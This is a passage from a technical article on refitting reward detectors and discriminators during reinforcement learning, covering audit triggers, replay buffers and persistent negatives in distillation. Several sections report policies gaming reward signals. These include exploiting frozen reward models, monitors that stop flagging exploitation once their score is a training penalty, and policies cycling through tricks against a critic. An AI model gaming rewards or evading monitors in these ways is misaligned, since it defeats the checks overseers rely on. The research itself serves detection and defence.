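| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |

Harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. Both reinforcement learning versions had the same KL penalty, which alone did not prevent the loss of variety. The gain in diversity also appeared across three random seeds and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system significantly higher than an earlier one trained without a discriminator, both for speed of adaptation and for sense of control. Doubling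 the weight of the discriminator's reward reduced harmony to 0.456. These comparisons test the discriminator, not the gate, so a fixed interval of 30 updates might have worked as well.

Wu and colleagues designed the gate to hold back a discriminator that is too strong. When the discriminator easily recognises the policy's chords, the extra reward is low, and further updates would only make it harder for the policy to learn. The gate does not test whether the discriminator is stale. If the policy matched the human data perfectly, the best discriminator would output 0.5, which gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. No policy can average more than that against a discriminator perfectly fitted to its current outputs, so an average above 1.0, which opens the gate, means the discriminator is already stale. An average of 0.9 also means it is stale, but the gate stays shut. The gate also stays shut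 when a stale discriminator gives scores that are too low.

The gate also doesn't check the frozen reward models, which the policy exploited by repeating simple chords. It would be hard to apply to an ordinary reward model, because the average score has no such ceiling. A rise could mean either that the policy is exploiting the reward model or that its answers have improved.

### Checks kept out of training and refitting

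A measurement becomes less trustworthy once training optimises it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested this by running 553 labelled responses through trained models and reading their internal states with frozen monitors. The monitor still flagged nearly all the exploiting responses when its score had been part of the reward. But when the score had been a direct penalty in the training loss, none of the four monitors flagged any of them by step 720, on any of three random seeds. Because the responses were the same ones as before, a drop in exploitation can't explain the monitors' failure to flag them. Replaying old examples requires no new labels, but it can't reveal new kinds of exploitation.

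Refitting can also spoil a check. If a developer adds the audit labels to the detector's training data and then repeats the audit on the same outputs, the detector may pass because it has memorised them. The developer can still use each batch of labels twice by auditing with it first, adding it to the next refit, and labelling a new batch for the next audit. If a developer keeps refitting until an audit looks good, the detector may have passed by chance, so there should also be a separate measure that never triggers a refit.

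A separate measure can still share the errors of the signal used in training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with a bias towards self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while one trained without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between two answers, the biased policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the same habits.

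A shared rubric can mislead even strong judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred a trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Judges from three companies would not have revealed this if they had all used the same rubric.

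Two outside measures are better than one if their errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the detectors. With two such measures, the developer can multiply the detectors' errors against one by their errors against the other and average the products, which cancels the measures' noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact checker with a separate judge, for example, instead of using two closely related language models.

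### Triggers compared with fixed intervals

Refitting on a trigger saves labels only if audits use few labels and refits are rare. Suppose a run lasts 500 steps and each refit needs 2,000 new labels. Refitting every 100 steps means four refits and 8,000 labels. Auditing 200 outputs every 20 steps takes 4,800 labels before any refit, so the trigger uses fewer labels than the fixed schedule with one refit and more with two. With the 172-out-of-200 rule, those 24 audits would produce about one false alarm on average. Reusing old audit labels changes this comparison, because ten audits supply enough labels for a refit.

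The trigger's main advantage is speed. If accuracy suddenly drops to 85%, the audits detect the drop after about 20 steps on average, while the fixed schedule takes about 50 steps to reach its next refit. Labelling time adds to both delays.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining when a measurement triggers it, using classifiers on changing streams of data such as network traffic and loan records. Each approach was limited to between 5 and 20 retrainings. When the classifiers stayed frozen between retrainings, fixed intervals gave higher accuracy than both kinds of trigger after sudden or gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data. Triggers did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

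One trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeded 27%, and it often used up its budget before anything had changed. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard error of about 3 points over 200 examples, so noise alone would often have pushed it past the threshold. The other trigger, a statistical test for changes in the error rate, left much of its budget unused and missed gradual drift, and a policy in training usually changes gradually too.

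Dasari used simple linear classifiers, and the data did not change in response to them. The true label also arrived after every prediction, which helps retraining triggers but rarely happens with language models. When the classifiers learned from each example as it arrived, no retraining rule was meaningfully better than never retraining.

Alarms can also come too early or miss exploitation entirely. Wang and colleagues tested how well several automated systems could find the step at which exploitation began in the logs of six runs. The best was off by 20 steps on average. Another put the start at step 158 when it was 460, and two simpler monitors each missed three of the six cases. The best system compares early and late outputs, so it would have less evidence if it were run during training.

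*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) frames the decision as a trade-off between the resources retraining takes and the harm from future mistakes. By that reasoning, an alarm early in a run is a stronger reason to refit, because the new detector will guide many more updates. If the alarm comes 20 steps before the end, returning to an earlier policy checkpoint may take fewer resources than refitting.

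## Keeping old examples when a detector is refit

A detector refit only on the policy's latest outputs may no longer recognise outputs that the policy has stopped producing, and the policy can go back to those later. The latest outputs are still useful for refitting, because the detector will next score outputs much like them.

Suppose the company refits its helpfulness detector every day, using only that day's answers. Judges reject padded answers, the detector learns to give them low scores, and the policy stops padding and starts inventing sources. A few weeks later the training data contains no padded answers, so nothing in the daily refit keeps their score low. If the score drifts back up, the policy can start padding again. Refitting every hour would not prevent this, because each refit would cover a shorter stretch of training and probably fewer of the policy's faults. Khorsandi and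 colleagues proved that data from earlier rounds helps repeated refitting to settle, which suggests keeping some of the old examples as a remedy.

### Forgetting in image discriminators

Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to lose the ability to do the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, argue that a GAN's discriminator faces a new task each time the generator changes. In their demonstration, the real data form eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator puts all its points near one cluster until the discriminator learns to reject them, then moves to the next. When the generator eventually returns to the cluster where it started, the discriminator no longer rejects those points.

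To measure the forgetting, they also trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They trained a new discriminator on each set in turn, without the earlier sets. After each round, it recognised far fewer of the previous set's images as fake. This probably exaggerates the problem, because they trained the discriminator to convergence on each set, whereas an ordinary one takes only a few steps before the generator changes. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, independently reached a similar conclusion and reported that the amount of forgetting depends on how much the generator's successive outputs differ.

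### Image history buffers

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, dealt with forgetting by storing old images. Their policy makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs without changing the direction of gaze. Every picture it has produced is still a fake, so the old pictures never need relabeling. Half of the fakes in each discriminator batch came from the current policy and half from a buffer of fixed size. After each update, new pictures replaced half a batch of randomly chosen old ones in the buffer. If such a buffer held ten batches, a picture would stay in it for 20 updates on average.

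Shrivastava and colleagues tested the refined pictures by training a second network on them and having it estimate gaze direction in real photographs. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 without. A network trained on the original rendered pictures had an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the buffer made the estimates worse.

A buffer takes up storage and halves the number of current outputs in each batch. Liang and colleagues avoided both costs by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

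(λ/2) × sum over weights of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θ̄ᵢ is an average of its earlier values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is large for weights that strongly affected the discriminator's loss on earlier images, so the penalty keeps those weights from changing much. The influence of earlier versions fades, because otherwise the poor discriminators from the start of training would hold back the later ones. On the eight clusters, the best setting without other constraints halved this influence about every 690 steps.

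That setting raised the Inception Score from 2.8 to 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for real data, and made training 16% slower. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty improved DCGAN's FID from 41.4 to 34.8. It improved a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty only from 30.2 to 29.7, perhaps because that discriminator already had a strong constraint. Liang and colleagues point out that their penalty in effect slows changes to each of the discriminator's weights. A discriminator that adapts quickly to the generator's latest change is likely to lose what it learned from earlier ones.

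### Bias towards old outputs

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations, and trained the discriminator on a buffer of movements from every version of the policy so far in the run. Their method needed about a tenth as many interactions with the simulator as earlier methods. The policy also learned from the buffer, so we don't know how much of the saving came from training the discriminator on old movements.

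A discriminator trained this way compares the demonstrations with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. In principle, this could be corrected by weighting the movements towards the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do with old comparisons. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the probabilities behind them are hard to estimate and the weighted updates can vary too much, and they found that the method worked well anyway. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) argues that, without the weights, imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed when the buffer is far from the current policy.

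In the chat model, keeping old examples can push the policy past the references. Suppose 30% of the reference answers are long and the policy, which started at 10%, has just reached 30% as well. If half of the policy answers in the discriminator's training data date from the start, only 20% of them are long. The best discriminator scores a long answer 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60 and a short one 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.47, so the policy gains by writing more long answers even though it already matches the references. If the old answers remained half of the policy data, this incentive would last until half of the policy's current answers were long.

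In practice, the benefit of keeping old examples may outweigh the bias. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks with randomly varied settings. The discriminator did best with the largest possible buffer of past behaviour.

Old examples are less of a problem for a reward model that judges correctness, because a wrong answer is still wrong after the policy changes. They can take up some of the reward model's capacity, but they don't change the score it should give. Developers often pool preference data across rounds for the same reason. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model, reports retraining a reward model on the policy's new answers with a replay mechanism that "incorporates 10% of historical data". This could mean that a tenth of the training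 set was old or that a tenth of the old data was reused.

If a probe reads the policy's own activations, the developer would need to store the old texts rather than the old activations, and run those texts through the current policy before each refit.

### Cycling in a language model

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (*Escaping the Verifier*, 2025) observed what looks like cycling in a language model. They trained one network to act both as a policy that answers questions and as a critic that compares the policy's answers with an expert's. The critic selects one answer as the expert's or outputs a tie. Half of the critic's training pairs contain the policy's current answers, and the other half contain answers from a buffer of every answer the policy has given so far.

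Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the policy was rotating through a set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic rated almost every comparison a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of the math test problems without the buffer and 41.3% with it. Training the model only to copy the expert answers gave 35.7%.

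The buffer did not always stop the swings. Rewards still oscillated when a larger model learned to write poetry, though the poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this oscillation could reflect real ambiguity, since a poem can be good in many styles.

### Persistent negatives

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta, September 2026) tests keeping old examples for a much shorter time. It starts from generative adversarial distillation, the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which trains a discriminator to score a teacher's answers above a student's. Each discriminator batch has 256 comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student answer. Half come from the current student and half from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, or about 16 steps'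 worth. The student still trains only on fresh answers.

Old comparisons replace fresh ones, so the pool mostly delays half of the training data without changing how many comparisons or updates the discriminator gets. Each comparison is also used about as often as it would be without the pool. It has a 50% chance of entering the batch while fresh and a 1-in-32 chance at each of its 16 steps in the pool, which adds up to one use on average.

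The paper illustrates the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. Up to a constant, the ideal score is the log of an answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability among the student answers in the training data. With fresh answers only, A therefore leads B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.77.

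If the pool holds equal numbers of A and B, the student answers in a batch are 35% A and 65% B, and the lead shrinks to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43, or about 2.01.

The discriminator still prefers A, but a sudden change in the student's answers now has less effect on the scores.

The smaller gap would make almost no difference to the policy in this example. GRPO, the algorithm that trains it, rescales the scores for each prompt to a standard deviation of one, so with only two possible scores the size of the gap cancels out. Ma and colleagues note that the pool affects the policy only if it changes the order or the relative spacing of the scores, which takes at least three kinds of answer. Suppose the student used to make many false claims and has recently begun refusing to answer instead:

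| Answer | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Ideal score, fresh only | Ideal score, half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| False | 5% | 1% | 49% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 1% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

When refit on fresh answers only, even a perfect discriminator scores false answers highest, because the student now gives them less often than the teacher does. Training would then push the student back towards false answers. Pooling old answers with fresh ones keeps the score for false answers low, but it also weakens the penalty for refusals, which are the student's current fault.

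Ma and colleagues treat keeping old answers as a trade-off between variance and bias. They measure a discriminator's error against the ideal score for the current student. The expected squared error is the variance of the learned score plus the square of its bias. Suppose that training on fresh answers alone gives a variance of 1.0 and no bias, and that adding a pool of old answers lowers the variance to 0.6. The pool then helps if it introduces a bias of 0.5, for a total error of 0.85, but does harm if the bias is 0.7, for a total of 1.09. The bias should be larger when the pool is older or the student changes faster.

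The analysis assumes that a pool lowers the variance but does not show when this happens. It also assumes that a discriminator trained on fresh answers has no bias. That is doubtful for a network that continues from its previous weights, because it may not have fully adjusted to the student's last few changes.

### Results with persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers from GPT-5 Chat. Three judge models scored both the students' answers and reference answers to four sets of prompts. The table gives the student's share of the combined score, averaged over the four sets. A share of 50% means a tie.

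| Student | Judge | Before distillation | Fresh answers only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added a modest 1.0 to 2.0 points. If a reference answer scored 8 out of 10, going from 48.7% to 49.9% would mean raising the student's score from about 7.6 to 8.0. But for the Qwen student, the pool's gain on both Qwen judges' scores was larger than the gain from distillation with fresh answers over the original model.

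The pool did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. The combinations share prompts and reference answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests. Ma and colleagues trained each student with three random seeds per method, too few to estimate the uncertainty well.

Just before each of 748 updates, they also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the current student's. The standard deviation of this accuracy over the run was 0.087 with fresh answers only and 0.068 with the pool. Accuracy fell below chance level (50%) six times without the pool and once with it. Each method was run once. Each discriminator faced its own student, so the steadier accuracy with the pool could partly reflect a student that changed more smoothly.

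The pool covers only about 2% of the run, so it has no examples of a fault that disappeared 100 steps ago for the discriminator to train on. It probably helps more by smoothing out sudden changes than by preventing the slow cycles that Cai and colleagues saw, which they dealt with by keeping every old answer.

### Equal numbers of updates, different detectors

Two detectors can get the same number of updates and still score the same answers differently. Ma and colleagues gave the final discriminators from both methods eight answers to each of 128 new prompts. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.80, so they often agreed but sometimes ranked the answers differently. The pool may not explain all of the difference, because the two students had also diverged by then. Two discriminators trained by the same method with different seeds might also disagree, but Ma and colleagues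 report no such comparison.

The choice of examples can also matter more than the number of updates. Orsini and colleagues doubled the number of discriminator batches per policy batch, which brought only a slight improvement, on the robot-hand tasks.

Refitting the detector less often also fills a pool of fixed size with older outputs. If each refit adds 256 comparisons, a pool of 4,096 spans 16 policy steps when the developer refits at every step, and 160 when the developer refits at every tenth. The older outputs protect better against the return of old faults but add more bias. An experiment that varied only the refit interval would therefore mix the effect of the interval with the effect of older data, unless the researchers resized the pool to cover the same number of policy steps.
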